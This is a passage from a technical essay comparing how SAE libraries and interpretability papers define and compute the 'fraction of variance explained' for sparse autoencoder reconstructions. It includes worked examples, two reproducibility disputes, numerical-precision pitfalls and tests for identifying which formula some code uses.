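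The same function returns an `l2_loss`, which is easy to mistake for the mean squared error. The library's README lists an "MSE loss" and defines it as the average squared distance between activation and reconstruction, but the code averages the distances without squaring them. In the four-token example, the mean squared error is 1.5 and the `l2_loss` is 1.207. The square of the `l2_loss`, here 1.457, can never exceed the mean squared error, so dividing it by the total variance of 10.5 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an upper limit on the FVE. This limit is 0.861, and the true value is 0.857. The library's score of 0.952 is above the limit, which shows that the score misses the offset. Users have to compute the total variance separately because the function doesn't return it.

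The result also depends on the shape of the input. The library's own buffer supplies a flat list of activation vectors, but users can pass activations from another source, arranged by sequence and position. The code then flattens the latents but not the activations, so it computes the variance across sequences separately at each position, with that position's mean as the baseline. If every sequence begins with the same start-of-text token, that token's activation is always the same and adds nothing to either sum. In a flat list, that activation is an outlier and could dominate the denominator.

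The `normalize_batch` option rescales each batch so that its vectors have an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. This suits only SAEs that take inputs of that size. If the user turned on activation scaling during training, the library adjusts the weights before saving so that the SAE takes raw activations. Turning on `normalize_batch` for such an SAE would give it vectors of the wrong length.

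The copy also includes a test that trains two small SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and compares their scores with stored values. The stored values are averages over ten batches of 4,096 activations, and they are useful because they include other measures of the same reconstructions.

| Measure | TopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 40 | 37.5 |
| `frac_variance_explained` | 0.958 | 0.899 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.948 | 0.879 |
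| Average length of output ÷ length of activation | 0.948 | 0.746 |
| Loss recovered | 0.949 | 0.811 |

The cosine similarity and the length ratio can be used to estimate the error on a typical token. For the TopK SAE, the squared error is about 10% of the activation's squared length, but by the function's measure, only 4.2% of the variance is unexplained. For the ReLU SAE, the two figures are about 25% and 10%. Unless the errors contain a large constant offset, which is unlikely after training, the longest activations must have smaller relative errors than the rest and much of the weight in the function's score. A per-token score for the TopK SAE would probably be closer to 0.90 than to 0.96 if the mean activation is short.

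The README's tables for an older set of Pythia-70M dictionaries include a "Variance Explained (%)" column, but the README's list of statistics doesn't define the term. Marks and colleagues measured the statistics with the library's evaluation code, so the column is presumably an earlier version of the same score. Among the dictionaries for feed-forward block outputs, the layer 2 dictionary has the highest variance explained (99%) and the lowest share of the model's prediction loss recovered (88%).

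### SAELens and SAEBench

SAEBench is the benchmark suite most likely to be reported with a newly published SAE. Chanin calls it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, but also found two of its metrics, other than variance explained, too unreliable to use.

Karvonen and colleagues describe measuring reconstruction by mean squared error or by loss recovered, and give a formula only for loss recovered. The suite also reports an explained variance, and the best account of it comes from Heimersheim, who traced the calculation in the code. The code computes the per-token ratio and then averages it over tokens. This is easy to miss because the lines that compute the two sums look like those of the pooled formula.

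According to Heimersheim, SAELens and SAEBench both worked this way. An SAE trained with dictionary_learning and evaluated with SAEBench could therefore have two different explained-variance scores. On the four tokens, the scores would be 0.952 and 0.769, one above and one below the reference value of 0.857.

Heimersheim contacted SAEBench's developers about a code change that would replace the per-token score or offer both versions, and expected to propose the same for SAELens. It is unknown whether the current version of either library includes this change. Explained variance does not appear in the notes for releases 6.11.1 to 6.14.2 of Decode Research's *SAELens* (2025). An "explained variance" from either library is therefore ambiguous unless the library version and formula are known.

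Those notes do list other changes that can alter a score even if the formula stays the same:

- Version 6.12.3 corrected the conversion of older TopK SAEs when the library loads them.
- Version 6.13.1 made the setting that adds a start-of-text token work when the user keeps documents separate instead of joining them into long sequences. The same settings can therefore produce different tokens before and after this version, and start-of-text tokens often have outlier activations.
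- Version 6.14.2 changed the defaults of the `run_evals()` function to match those of the command-line tool.

The first and last of these came out about two weeks apart, in September and October 2025. By October 28, Decode Research had reached version 6.20.1. "Evaluated with SAELens" therefore does not precisely describe a method.

SAEBench has also changed since Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version in December 2024. For version 1.0, released in March 2025, they changed how they trained the ReLU SAEs and added evaluations that altered some of the earlier findings. Their online browser keeps the results from December 2024 and January 2025 as separate releases. The package, now at version 0.6.0, continues to change along with SAELens and its other dependencies. The developers maintain a separate branch for reproducing the paper's figures, `stable_paper_version`, which fixes the version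 of every dependency.

Newer suites exist too, such as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, which tests SAEs on synthetic activations and uses the reference definition.

### OpenAI, sparsify and Overcomplete

The paper by Gao and colleagues uses the mean as its baseline, but it is unknown whether the training code they released at OpenAI does too. A function called "normalized mean squared error" could just as well divide each token's squared error by that token's squared length.

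On activations already scaled to length 1, the result would be the uncentered ratio, which is the paper's figure divided by $1 + r$, where $r$ is the squared length of the mean divided by the total variance. Scoring an output equal to the mean activation on every token shows which definition is in use, because its normalized error is 1 under the paper's definition and $1/(1 + r)$ under the alternative.

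EleutherAI's library sparsify "roughly" follows the recipe of Gao and colleagues, according to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*. Version 1.3.0 of the documentation has no formula for a reconstruction score, so the baseline is unknown too. Its example command for training on Llama 3 8B sets a batch size of one sequence of 2,048 tokens. If the library subtracts the mean of the tokens in memory, the baseline may be the mean of a single sequence. That would lower the score, because tokens from one document tend to be correlated.

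The Kempner Institute documents that a score of 0 from Overcomplete's `r2_score` function means the reconstruction is as good as the mean, so the baseline is the mean. It doesn't document whether the function pools the coordinates or averages their separate scores. If the function follows the usual definition of R squared, its score for the four tokens would be 0.857 with pooling and 0.45 with averaging.

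The documentation of the library's `l0` function is also misleading, because it describes the result as the average number of zero elements, whereas L0 normally counts the nonzero ones. This is probably a wording error, but it is worth checking what the function counts before using it to match SAEs by L0.

### General-purpose functions

Some people use a general statistics function instead of an SAE library. *Explained Variance*, in Lightning AI's TorchMetrics library, computes one minus the ratio of the error variance to the target variance. This resembles the formula in dictionary_learning, but by default the function scores each coordinate separately and takes the unweighted mean.

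On the four tokens, the error in the first coordinate is always 1, so the error's variance is zero and the coordinate gets a perfect score of 1. The autoencoder loses all variation in the second coordinate, which therefore scores 0. The average is 0.5, compared with 0.952 from dictionary_learning.

scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score* has the same default and also gives 0.5. It has a special rule for coordinates that never vary, where the ratio would require division by zero. Such a coordinate gets a score of 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if it isn't. Because every coordinate has the same weight, a layer with many inactive neurons could have a score that depends largely on this rule. In the pooled formula, a constant coordinate adds nothing to the denominator, so it needs no special treatment.

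### The libraries side by side

In the table below, "unknown" means that the entry can't be determined from published code or a named account. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the four tokens as a single batch.

| Source | Name of score | Inputs scored | Baseline and whose mean | How it aggregates | Constant offset | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, dictionary_learning, copy stored in June 2025 | `frac_variance_explained` | Whatever the user passes, with no masking | Mean of each batch | Pools within a batch, then averages batch scores | Ignored | 0.952 |
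| SAELens, as Heimersheim described it | Explained variance | Depends on settings | Mean, but whose is unknown | Averages per-token ratios | Counted | 0.769 |
| SAELens 6.20.1 | Unknown | Depends on settings | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SAEBench, as Heimersheim described it | Explained variance | Depends on settings | Mean, but whose is unknown | Averages per-token ratios | Counted | 0.769 |
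| *SAE Bench* 0.6.0 | Unknown | Depends on settings | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's released code | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| EleutherAI's sparsify 1.3.0 | Unknown | Activations computed during the run | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kempner Institute, Overcomplete | `r2_score` | Whatever the user passes | Mean, but whose is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
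| Lightning AI, TorchMetrics | Explained variance | Whatever the user passes | Mean of the data passed | Averages over coordinates by default | Ignored | 0.5 |
| scikit-learn | `explained_variance_score` | Whatever the user passes | Mean of the data passed | Averages over coordinates by default | Ignored | 0.5 |

### What papers report

Papers generally define their score more clearly than library documentation does, but their definitions can still be ambiguous. Morelli and colleagues compared an FVU above 1 with a zero vector, although their formula uses the mean. In their SAE equations, the decoder has no bias term, so the SAE outputs zero when all its latents are off, which may explain the comparison.

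We have not confirmed which formulas Llama Scope and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* use for their scores. The second paper splits SAE reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a "nonlinear" remainder. Choosing the latents by optimization for each activation, instead of using the encoder, raised the fraction of variance explained but only slightly reduced the nonlinear error.

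The size of that improvement depends on the baseline. If $r$ is 1, an increase of 0.04 in the centered score corresponds to an increase of 0.02 in the uncentered score.

The next table covers these papers and several others from earlier sections. Its last column again shows the result of each formula on the four tokens, using the mean of those tokens where the formula needs a mean. The results include no preprocessing except the scaling to unit length for Gao and colleagues.

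| Source | Name of score | Inputs scored | Baseline and whose mean | How it aggregates | Constant offset | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Normalized mean squared error | Activations scaled to unit length | Mean, but whose is unknown | Pools | Counted | −2.54 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma Scope | FVU | Activations without special tokens | Mean, but whose is unknown | Pools | Counted | 0.857 |
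| Llama Scope | Unknown | Llama-3.1-8B activations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* | Fraction of variance explained | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weights & Biases report | Fraction of variance explained | Neurons of a one-layer model | Mean, but whose is unknown | Pools | Ignored | 0.952 |
| Delisle and Tan | FVU | Raw activations, with and without outliers | Mean of the training data | Pools | Counted | 0.857 |
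| Morelli and colleagues | FVU | CLIP image representations | Mean of the data scored | Pools | Counted | 0.857 |
| *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* | FVE | Sentence embeddings | Mean of the data scored | Pools | Counted | 0.857 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | Explained variance | Synthetic activations | Mean of the data scored | Pools | Counted | 0.857 |
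| *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | FVE | Token activations | Mean, but whose is unknown | Pools | Ignored | 0.952 |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* | FVU | Centered and normalized CLIP embeddings | Mean, but whose is unknown | Averages per-item ratios | Counted | 0.769 |
| Du and colleagues | Normalized mean squared error | Centered and unit-normalized activations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

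### Which scores are comparable

The five papers with 0.857 in the last column use the same or nearly the same formula. Their scores come from different models and data, but differences in the formula add little to the variation between them. The figures from Gemma Scope and from Delisle and Tan are the most comparable, if both exclude the same tokens.

The scores from dictionary_learning, the Weights & Biases report, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, and Baker and Li form a second group. They can be compared with the first group's scores if the SAE has almost no constant error and the batches are large and well shuffled.

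*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* uses the same per-token formula that Heimersheim found in SAELens and SAEBench. Per-token scores are fine for ranking SAEs on one set of activations, but they shouldn't be compared with pooled scores. The explained variance in a dictionary_learning training log therefore shouldn't be compared with the one on SAEBench's results page. Loss recovered is a better metric for comparing these two sources, because Karvonen and colleagues' paper uses the same formula for it as the dictionary_learning code. The text and context length must still match.

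Gao and colleagues' figures differ from the others because of the scaling to unit length. Du and colleagues' figures can't be classified without knowing their baseline. The defaults in TorchMetrics and scikit-learn match each other but don't match any of the SAE-specific formulas in the tables.

Formulas are missing most often from software documentation. The dictionary_learning README, the *SAE Bench* package page, the sparsify documentation and the Overcomplete documentation all describe tools that people use to evaluate SAEs, but none gives a formula for explained variance. In the table of papers, nine of the twelve rows have a known formula. The other three are unconfirmed, and some of those papers may still give one. The choice of mean is much harder to establish, and only four of the twelve rows have a definite answer.

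## Two disputes over reported scores

In two public exchanges, researchers could not reproduce each other's explained variance figures. Each time, someone soon noticed that the code did not subtract the mean activation, but another problem turned out to matter more.

### Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream at each layer. Each had about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text (OpenWebText), in sequences of 128 tokens. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reported a variance explained of 99.15% at layer 0, falling to 91.12% at layer 10. When an SAE's output replaced the real activation, GPT-2's prediction loss was between 3.32 and 3.57, compared with 3.3 for the unmodified model.

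Sam Marks, one of the developers of dictionary_learning, picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random and scored the SAEs for those layers with separate code. He then repeated the test on OpenWebText. The last column gives the prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the model's original activations.

| Layer | Evaluation | Variance explained | L0 | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bloom | 98.37% | 14.7 | 3.33 |
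| 1 | Marks, first attempt | 92% | 17.5 | 5.95 |
| 1 | Marks, OpenWebText | 95% | 15 | 6.45 |
| 7 | Bloom | 93.08% | 57.3 | 3.45 |
| 7 | Marks, first attempt | 82% | 65.4 | 4.29 |
| 7 | Marks, OpenWebText | 86% | 59.2 | 4.38 |

The L0 figures on OpenWebText nearly match, so a difference in sparsity doesn't account for the gap in variance explained. The gap is proportionally larger in unexplained variance. Marks found three times as much as Bloom at layer 1 (5% against 1.6%) and twice as much at layer 7.

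Marks noticed that Bloom's code squared and summed the activations without first subtracting their mean. The score therefore used zero as its baseline, which makes it too high. Bloom agreed, recomputed the scores with the mean subtracted, and reported "very similar results", but did not give the new figures.

The size of the gap also counts against the missing mean as the main cause. Centering alone would lower the layer 1 score from 98.37% to 95% only if the squared length of the mean were 2.1 times the total variance. For layer 7, the two would have to be about equal. Simon and colleagues measured a ratio below 1 for GPT-2, at least on layer-normalized vectors. With a ratio below 1, centering would leave the layer 1 score above about 96.7%.

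Bloom and Marks may also have aggregated differently, although neither mentioned this. The expression Marks quoted from Bloom's code, `.pow(2).sum(-1)`, sums the squares for each token separately. If the code then divided token by token, as SAELens did when Heimersheim examined it about a year later, Bloom's score was an average of per-token ratios. dictionary_learning instead pools the tokens in a batch. This difference would normally have made Bloom's scores lower than Marks's, so it can't explain why they were higher.

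Marks worried more about the prediction losses. At layer 1, the SAE that explained 95% of the variance raised GPT-2's loss to 6.45, nearly twice Bloom's figure. The layer 7 SAE explained less of the variance but raised the loss less. Bloom had generated text with an SAE's output in place of the model's activations and found the text about as good as usual, which seemed to rule out losses as high as Marks's.

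Bloom guessed an 80% chance of a simple bug and first suspected that Marks had read the activations from the wrong place. In Bloom's numbering, layer 0 is the embeddings and layer 1 is the residual stream after the first block, so it is easy to be one layer off. But Marks had already checked that the activations matched those from TransformerLens, the library that Bloom's tutorial uses. The similar L0 figures also supported the view that the activations were correct.

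The text was another possible cause. Switching to OpenWebText raised Marks's explained variance by three or four points but left the losses as bad as before. Explained variance rose because the SAEs made smaller errors, as one would expect on the kind of text they were trained on. Marks's mean squared error fell from 0.11 to 0.069 at layer 1 and from 1.1 to 0.81 at layer 7. The variance per coordinate, found by dividing each error by the unexplained fraction, hardly changed. It was about 1.4 on both texts at layer 1, and 6.1 and 5.8 at layer 7.

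Bloom also proposed an explanation that turned out to be wrong. Bloom loaded one of Marks's dictionaries and got a very high L0 and a large error. Bloom's SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the input before encoding, and Bloom concluded that Marks's did not. Adding the bias back to the input gave reasonable results. Marks then pointed to the line of code that subtracts the bias. When Bloom tried the same correction on the rest of Marks's residual-stream dictionaries, it helped some but not others, and Bloom dropped the explanation.

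Logan Riggs found the main cause. Riggs loaded Bloom's SAEs, got scores close to Bloom's, and saw that performance dropped sharply beyond the 128th token. Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on sequences of 128 tokens, the length used in training, while Marks had used sequences of any length. Marks replicated Bloom's results after restricting the evaluation to 128 tokens.

The likely reason is that GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the activation at each position in the sequence, and an SAE trained on 128-token sequences is never trained on the vectors for later positions. Its errors rise steeply at those positions, most of all at layers 1 to 4. Marks's own dictionary for layer 1 of Pythia-70M showed no such drop, although it was also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens. This fits the explanation, because Pythia encodes position inside the attention calculation instead of adding a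 vector. Marks mentioned another possible reason for the lack of a drop, that the Pythia dictionaries were trained on sequences of varying length.

Longer contexts also lowered the FVE in Delisle and Tan's test on Pythia-160M, but mostly because outliers made up less of the variance. The FVE alone doesn't distinguish that case from Marks's test, where the prediction loss shows that the SAEs really were failing.

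Marks posted no new variance figures for 128-token sequences, so we can't tell exactly how many points came from context length and how many from the missing mean. Marks was also unsure which length gives the fairer score. The SAEs did well at the task they were trained for but would do poorly on ordinary long texts.

Bloom's and Marks's mean squared errors also differed, mostly because of scale. Both averaged over coordinates as well as tokens, but Marks described Bloom's training loss as the squared error divided by the variance. Another commenter quoted a line of code from Bloom's repository that instead divides the squared error by the square root of each token's summed squares after centering. The result doubles when the activations double, so it is neither a mean squared error nor an FVU.

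### Heimersheim's k-means comparison

The second exchange began with a test of what a high explained variance means. One might take an SAE's high score as evidence that activations really are sums of a few learned directions, so Heimersheim checked whether a method that doesn't assume this could reconstruct activations as well.

The method was k-means clustering, which finds a fixed number of center points and replaces each activation with the nearest one. It resembles an SAE with exactly one active latent per token. Heimersheim ran it on the residual stream of Pythia-70M at layers 3 and 4, with 4,096 or 16,384 clusters, and compared it with SAEs with the same numbers of latents. The SAE scores came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and SAEBench results. Both evaluations used OpenWebText with 128 tokens of context, so the problem with Bloom's dictionaries did not arise.

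Heimersheim first reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. A second method, which kept the largest principal components and clustered what remained, beat the SAEs at most values of L0.

These results were suspicious because a TopK SAE with one active latent could in principle learn the cluster centers. SAEs with 20 active latents should therefore do at least as well as clustering, and Heimersheim could not explain why they did so badly.

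Josh Engels, another interpretability researcher, tried to reproduce the clustering score and got only 60%. In a comment on Heimersheim's thread, *StefanHex's Shortform*, Engels explained that Heimersheim's code had not subtracted the mean. When Engels used that code's formula, his score rose from 60% to 72%. Heimersheim agreed and recomputed the scores. The table gives the results for clustering on a million activations.

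| Layer | Clusters | Score, zero baseline | Score, mean baseline | Unexplained fraction, mean ÷ zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.889 | 0.857 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 0.902 | 0.874 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.804 | 0.720 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.826 | 0.751 | 1.43 |

Heimersheim put the difference at 3–8%, meaning percentage points. The last column is the factor $1 + r$ that converts between the two baselines. It depends only on the activations, so it should be, and is, the same for every method at a given layer. The scores for clustering combined with principal components give the same two values, except for a few scores so close to 1 that rounding hides the ratio.

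Engels's figures fit too. The unexplained fractions were 0.40 and 0.28, a ratio of 1.43, which matches the value for layer 4. Engels did not name the layer, but the missing mean seems to account for the whole difference between the two implementations. It doesn't explain why Heimersheim's clustering still scored at least 72% after the correction, while Engels's scored 60%. The two may have used different numbers of clusters or different amounts of training data.

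Even with the mean subtracted, the comparison with SAEs made little sense. The larger problem, as Engels pointed out, was that Heimersheim had pooled the errors and the variance across tokens for clustering, while the SAE scores from Neuronpedia were averages of per-token ratios. Per-token scores are normally lower, so comparing the two favored clustering.

To settle this, Heimersheim wrote code that computes both scores from the same reconstructions of 100,000 activations, using the mean of those activations as the baseline for both.

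The revised post uses the pooled formula for every method. Clustering explains 72–87% of the variance, which is comparable to plain SAEs but less than better SAEs, many of which explain more than 90%. Clustering with principal components no longer beats plain SAEs but does about as well.

The new range for clustering, 72–87%, spans the mean-baseline scores in the table, so subtracting the mean was enough to lower the top figure from 90% to 87%. The conclusion about SAEs changed mainly because they scored higher under the pooled formula. Heimersheim therefore called the missing mean a minor change and the different definition a major one.

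Two details of the code could still favor clustering. The code shuffles individual activations before splitting them into training and evaluation sets, so both sets contain tokens from the same documents. It also scores every position, including the first, where outliers are common. If a few extreme tokens account for much of the variance, a few cluster centers can reproduce them.

Heimersheim called the work a weekend experiment and did not consider the corrected result evidence for or against SAEs. The SAEs in the comparison may also have been weak. Engels got similar results in a quick test on GPT-2, where clustering with 3,072 centers explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active latents explained 95%. An SAE with only four active latents did about as well as clustering.

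### Which comparisons survive a change of formula

Heimersheim found that the pooled and per-token unexplained fractions were roughly proportional, with a different ratio at layer 3 than at layer 4. Either formula should therefore rank autoencoders within a layer in about the same order, but only if all the scores being compared use the same one.

Mixing the formulas can reverse a ranking even at one layer. Suppose an SAE at layer 3 has a pooled FVE of 0.90, higher than the 0.874 for clustering with 16,384 centers. If the SAE's per-token unexplained fraction is 1.4 times the pooled one, a source that averages per-token ratios will report 0.86 for the same SAE, and clustering will appear better.

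The evidence for proportionality comes from one small model, two adjacent layers and one family of SAEs. Proportionality also requires that relative errors be unrelated to a token's distance from the mean. SAEs of similar design may meet this condition, but clustering could easily distribute its errors differently from SAEs. Two SAEs with nearly equal scores could also swap ranks.

Changing the baseline preserves rankings within a layer but not across layers. With the factors from Heimersheim's data, a score of 0.85 against the zero baseline corresponds to an FVE of 0.807 at layer 3 and 0.785 at layer 4.

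Bloom's layer 1 SAE outscored the layer 7 SAE in all three evaluations, despite the changes in text, context length and formula. The layer 7 score ranged from 82% to 93%. A new layer 7 SAE that scored 88% in Marks's evaluation on OpenWebText would look worse than Bloom's if compared with the 93.08% that Bloom published, even though Bloom's SAE scored 86% in the same evaluation.

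## Computing, checking and reporting the score

The reference definition needs only four running totals: the number of tokens $N$, the sum of the activation vectors $\mathbf{s}$, the sum of their squared lengths $Q$, and the sum of the squared errors $E$. The code adds each batch to the totals, discards the batch, and divides once at the end:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E}{Q - \lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert^2 / N}.$$

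The denominator is the total sum of squares, by the identity that also links the mean and zero baselines. In PyTorch, with unwanted tokens already removed:

```python
n, s, q, e = 0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0
for x, x_hat in batches:                 # each has shape (tokens, d)
    x, x_hat = x.double(), x_hat.double()
    n += x.shape[0]
    s = s + x.sum(0)
    q += (x ** 2).sum()
    e += ((x - x_hat) ** 2).sum()
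fve = 1 - e / (q - (s ** 2).sum() / n)
```

On the four-token example, the totals grow as follows.

| Token added | $N$ | $\mathbf{s}$ | $Q$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 1) | 1 | (12, 1) | 145 | 2 |
| (8, −1) | 2 | (20, 0) | 210 | 4 |
| (14, 0) | 3 | (34, 0) | 406 | 5 |
| (6, 0) | 4 | (40, 0) | 442 | 6 |

The total sum of squares is 442 − 1600/4 = 42, and the FVE is 1 − 6/42 = 0.857. Apart from rounding, the result doesn't depend on how the tokens are batched.

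The same loop can produce most of the other scores. $E/Q$ is the uncentered FVU. A fifth total, the sum of the error vectors, gives the version that ignores a constant offset. Storing $Q$ and $E$ separately for each coordinate gives the per-dimension average. The per-token ratio needs a second pass, because each token's denominator depends on a mean that isn't known until the first pass ends.

### Loss of precision in the subtraction

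Chan, Golub and Leveque warn in *Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance* (1983) that this one-pass subtraction can be numerically "disastrous". If the mean is large, $Q$ and $\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert^2/N$ are large and nearly equal. Subtracting them cancels their leading digits, and the result may be mostly rounding error.

Adding 10,000 to the first coordinate of every activation and output in the example should leave the FVE at 0.857. But it raises $Q$ to 400,800,442, and single precision can store only multiples of 32 in that range. Summing the squares one at a time in single precision gives a difference of 32 instead of 42, and an FVE of 0.81.

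Chan and colleagues measure the danger by a condition number $\kappa$, which is roughly the mean divided by the standard deviation. For activation vectors, $\kappa^2$ corresponds to $1 + r$, the factor that converts between the two baselines. The relative error of the subtraction is at most about $N\kappa^2 u$, where $u$ is the rounding error of the number format. For a million values and the $r$ of 225 found in AlphaFold3, this bound is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ in double precision, but about 13 in single precision, which is too large to guarantee any accuracy. Actual errors are usually far below the bound. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the pairs' sums in pairs, and so on, replaces $N$ in the bound with $\log_2 N$ and lowers the single-precision bound to about 0.0003.

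Sixteen-bit formats are much worse. In bfloat16, which many language models use, a running total that grows by 1 per token stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Li takes activations from the model in bfloat16 and converts them to single precision before subtracting the mean. The conversion has to come before any sums, and it can't restore digits already lost to rounding in the model's format.

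Double-precision totals are the simplest remedy and nearly always enough. Where the hardware doesn't support them, the code can subtract a fixed vector close to the mean from every activation before updating $\mathbf{s}$ and $Q$. A rough estimate is enough, since Chan and colleagues show that subtracting even a randomly chosen data point reduces $\kappa^2$ to 2 on average. In the example, subtracting the first token's activation, (12, 1), from all four activations makes $Q$ 62 and $\mathbf{s}$ (−8, −4), and 62 − 80/4 is again 42. Chan and colleagues caution that the first value is a poor choice if the data begin with something unusual, as a text does when its first token is an outlier. The mean of the first batch, excluding special tokens, is safer.

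A two-pass computation finds the mean first and then adds up squared distances from it, which avoids the problem but requires storing the activations or running the model twice. It is also possible to keep a mean and a sum of squares for each batch and merge them:

$$T_{AB} = T_A + T_B + \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B} \lVert \mathbf{m}_A - \mathbf{m}_B \rVert^2.$$

Here $T$ is a batch's sum of squared distances from its own mean $\mathbf{m}$, and $n$ is its number of tokens. Every term is positive or zero, so adding them doesn't cancel large numbers against each other. Merging tokens 1 and 3 with tokens 2 and 4 gives 2.5 + 2.5 + 37 = 42. Welford's method, which updates the mean after every token, is the special case in which $B$ is a single token. Merging also suits evaluations spread over several processors.

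Severe cancellation can make the computed denominator negative, which makes the FVE greater than 1. A correct computation can't produce such a score, so it always means there is a fault in the code.

### Finding out which formula some code uses

Running the code on data with known answers is quicker than reading the source, where a step like the per-token division that Heimersheim found in SAEBench is easy to miss. The table gives the score of the four tokens under each convention, then the scores of three artificial outputs.

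| Convention | The autoencoder | (10, 0) every time | (0, 0) every time | Activation plus (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference definition | 0.857 | 0 | −9.52 | 0.905 |
| Zero baseline, pooled | 0.986 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Baseline (9, 0), carried over from training data | 0.870 | 0.087 | −8.61 | 0.913 |
| Pooled, constant offset ignored | 0.952 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Per-token ratio | 0.769 | 0 | −13.1 | 0.869 |
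| Per-token ratio, zero baseline | 0.981 | 0.841 | 0 | 0.986 |
| Per-dimension average | 0.45 | 0 | −5 | 0.95 |
| Per-dimension average, constant offset ignored | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Batch means, tokens 1 and 3, then 2 and 4 | −0.20 | −7.4 | −87.4 | 0.20 |
| Average of batch scores, tokens 1 and 2, then 3 and 4 | 0.769 | 0 | −13.1 | 0.869 |
| Each token scaled to unit length, pooled | −2.54 | −28.1 | −182 | −1.52 |

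A reconstruction that always outputs the mean of the activations should score exactly 0. A clearly positive score shows that the baseline is the zero vector or a mean from other data. A negative score suggests that the calculation uses batch means or that the activations were rescaled.

Scoring an all-zero reconstruction distinguishes the remaining formulas. The reference definition gives $-r$. A score of 0 means that the code either uses zero as the baseline or ignores constant offsets, and the score for reconstructing every input as the mean shows which.

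The exact activations plus a constant test for the offset directly. Code that scores them as perfect is subtracting the mean error.

You can detect a per-dimension average by multiplying the activations and outputs by the same random rotation matrix and recomputing the score. The autoencoder itself doesn't need to change. A rotation of 45 degrees raises the two per-dimension scores in the table to 0.852 and 0.951 and leaves the others unchanged.

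The score should not change when the tokens are reshuffled into different batches. If it does, the code uses batch means, averages batch scores, or both. Two pairings of the four tokens distinguish these cases: pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 changes the reference score (to 0.769) only if the code averages batch scores, while pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 changes it (to 0.838) only if the code uses batch means. Reshuffling is also the only one of these tests that distinguishes averaged batch scores from per-token ratios, because their rows in the table are identical.

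Some evaluators accept only a complete SAE. Setting all its decoder weights to zero makes it output its decoder bias on every token, and the bias can then be set to the mean or to zero. Scikit-learn's R squared function with variance weighting is a convenient independent check on custom code, using a sample that fits in memory.

### Which published figures can be converted

A reader can convert a published figure to the reference definition if the missing quantity is a property of the data or a single known number.

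| Published figure | Also needed | FVU under the reference definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error per token | Total variance | Error ÷ total variance |
| Uncentered FVU | $r$ at the same layer, on the same tokens | FVU × $(1 + r)$ |
| FVU with batch means, summed before dividing | Batch size $B$ and correlation $\rho$ within batches | FVU × $(1 - 1/B)(1 - \rho)$ on average |
| Unexplained fraction with offset ignored | Squared length of the mean error, and total variance | Fraction + squared length ÷ total variance |
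| FVU with a mean from other data | Squared distance between the two means, and total variance | FVU × (1 + squared distance ÷ total variance) |

Papers rarely report $\rho$, but it is close to zero if the tokens were thoroughly shuffled, and the batch size alone is then enough. A mean squared error per entry must first be multiplied by the number of entries.

Conversion also magnifies rounding error. An uncentered score of 0.986 and an $r$ of 9.52 give an FVE of 0.853 for the four tokens, but the true value is 0.857. With an $r$ of 225, rounding the uncentered score to three decimals can shift the converted FVE by up to 0.11.

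A pooled score cannot be converted to a per-token or per-dimension score, or the reverse, because per-token and per-dimension scores depend on how the errors are distributed across tokens and dimensions. Suppose another autoencoder made squared errors of 1, 1, 2 and 2 on the four tokens, instead of 2, 2, 1 and 1. Its pooled FVE would still be 0.857, but its per-token score would be 0.838 instead of 0.769. If all 6 units of error were in the first coordinate, the per-dimension average would be 0.925 instead of 0.45. Scores on unit-length activations, averages of batch scores, and scores that include different tokens cannot be converted either. In all these cases, someone has to run the autoencoder again.

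### Sampling noise

Even with a fixed formula, the score depends on which tokens are in the sample, as Li's two samples showed for one layer of Pythia-70M. The full results cover eight training runs at each of two layers.

| Layer | 512 positions | 1,048,576 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1090–0.1094 | 0.1128–0.1131 |
| 4 | 0.155–0.156 | 0.1543–0.1559 |

At layer 3, the scores of the eight runs differ by no more than 0.0004 on either sample, but changing the sample shifts all of them by almost 0.004. The spread between training runs is therefore a poor guide to sampling noise, because all eight SAEs are scored on the same tokens, and anything unusual about those tokens affects all eight scores similarly. At layer 4 there is no clear shift.

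The 512 positions in the smaller sample each come from a different sequence in a validation file, while Li drew the larger sample separately after training. Li's training data has 2,047 activations per sequence, so a million consecutive activations would cover only about 512 sequences. Since tokens from one document resemble each other, such a sample would be much less than 2,000 times as informative as the smaller one. A report should give the number of documents as well as the number of tokens.

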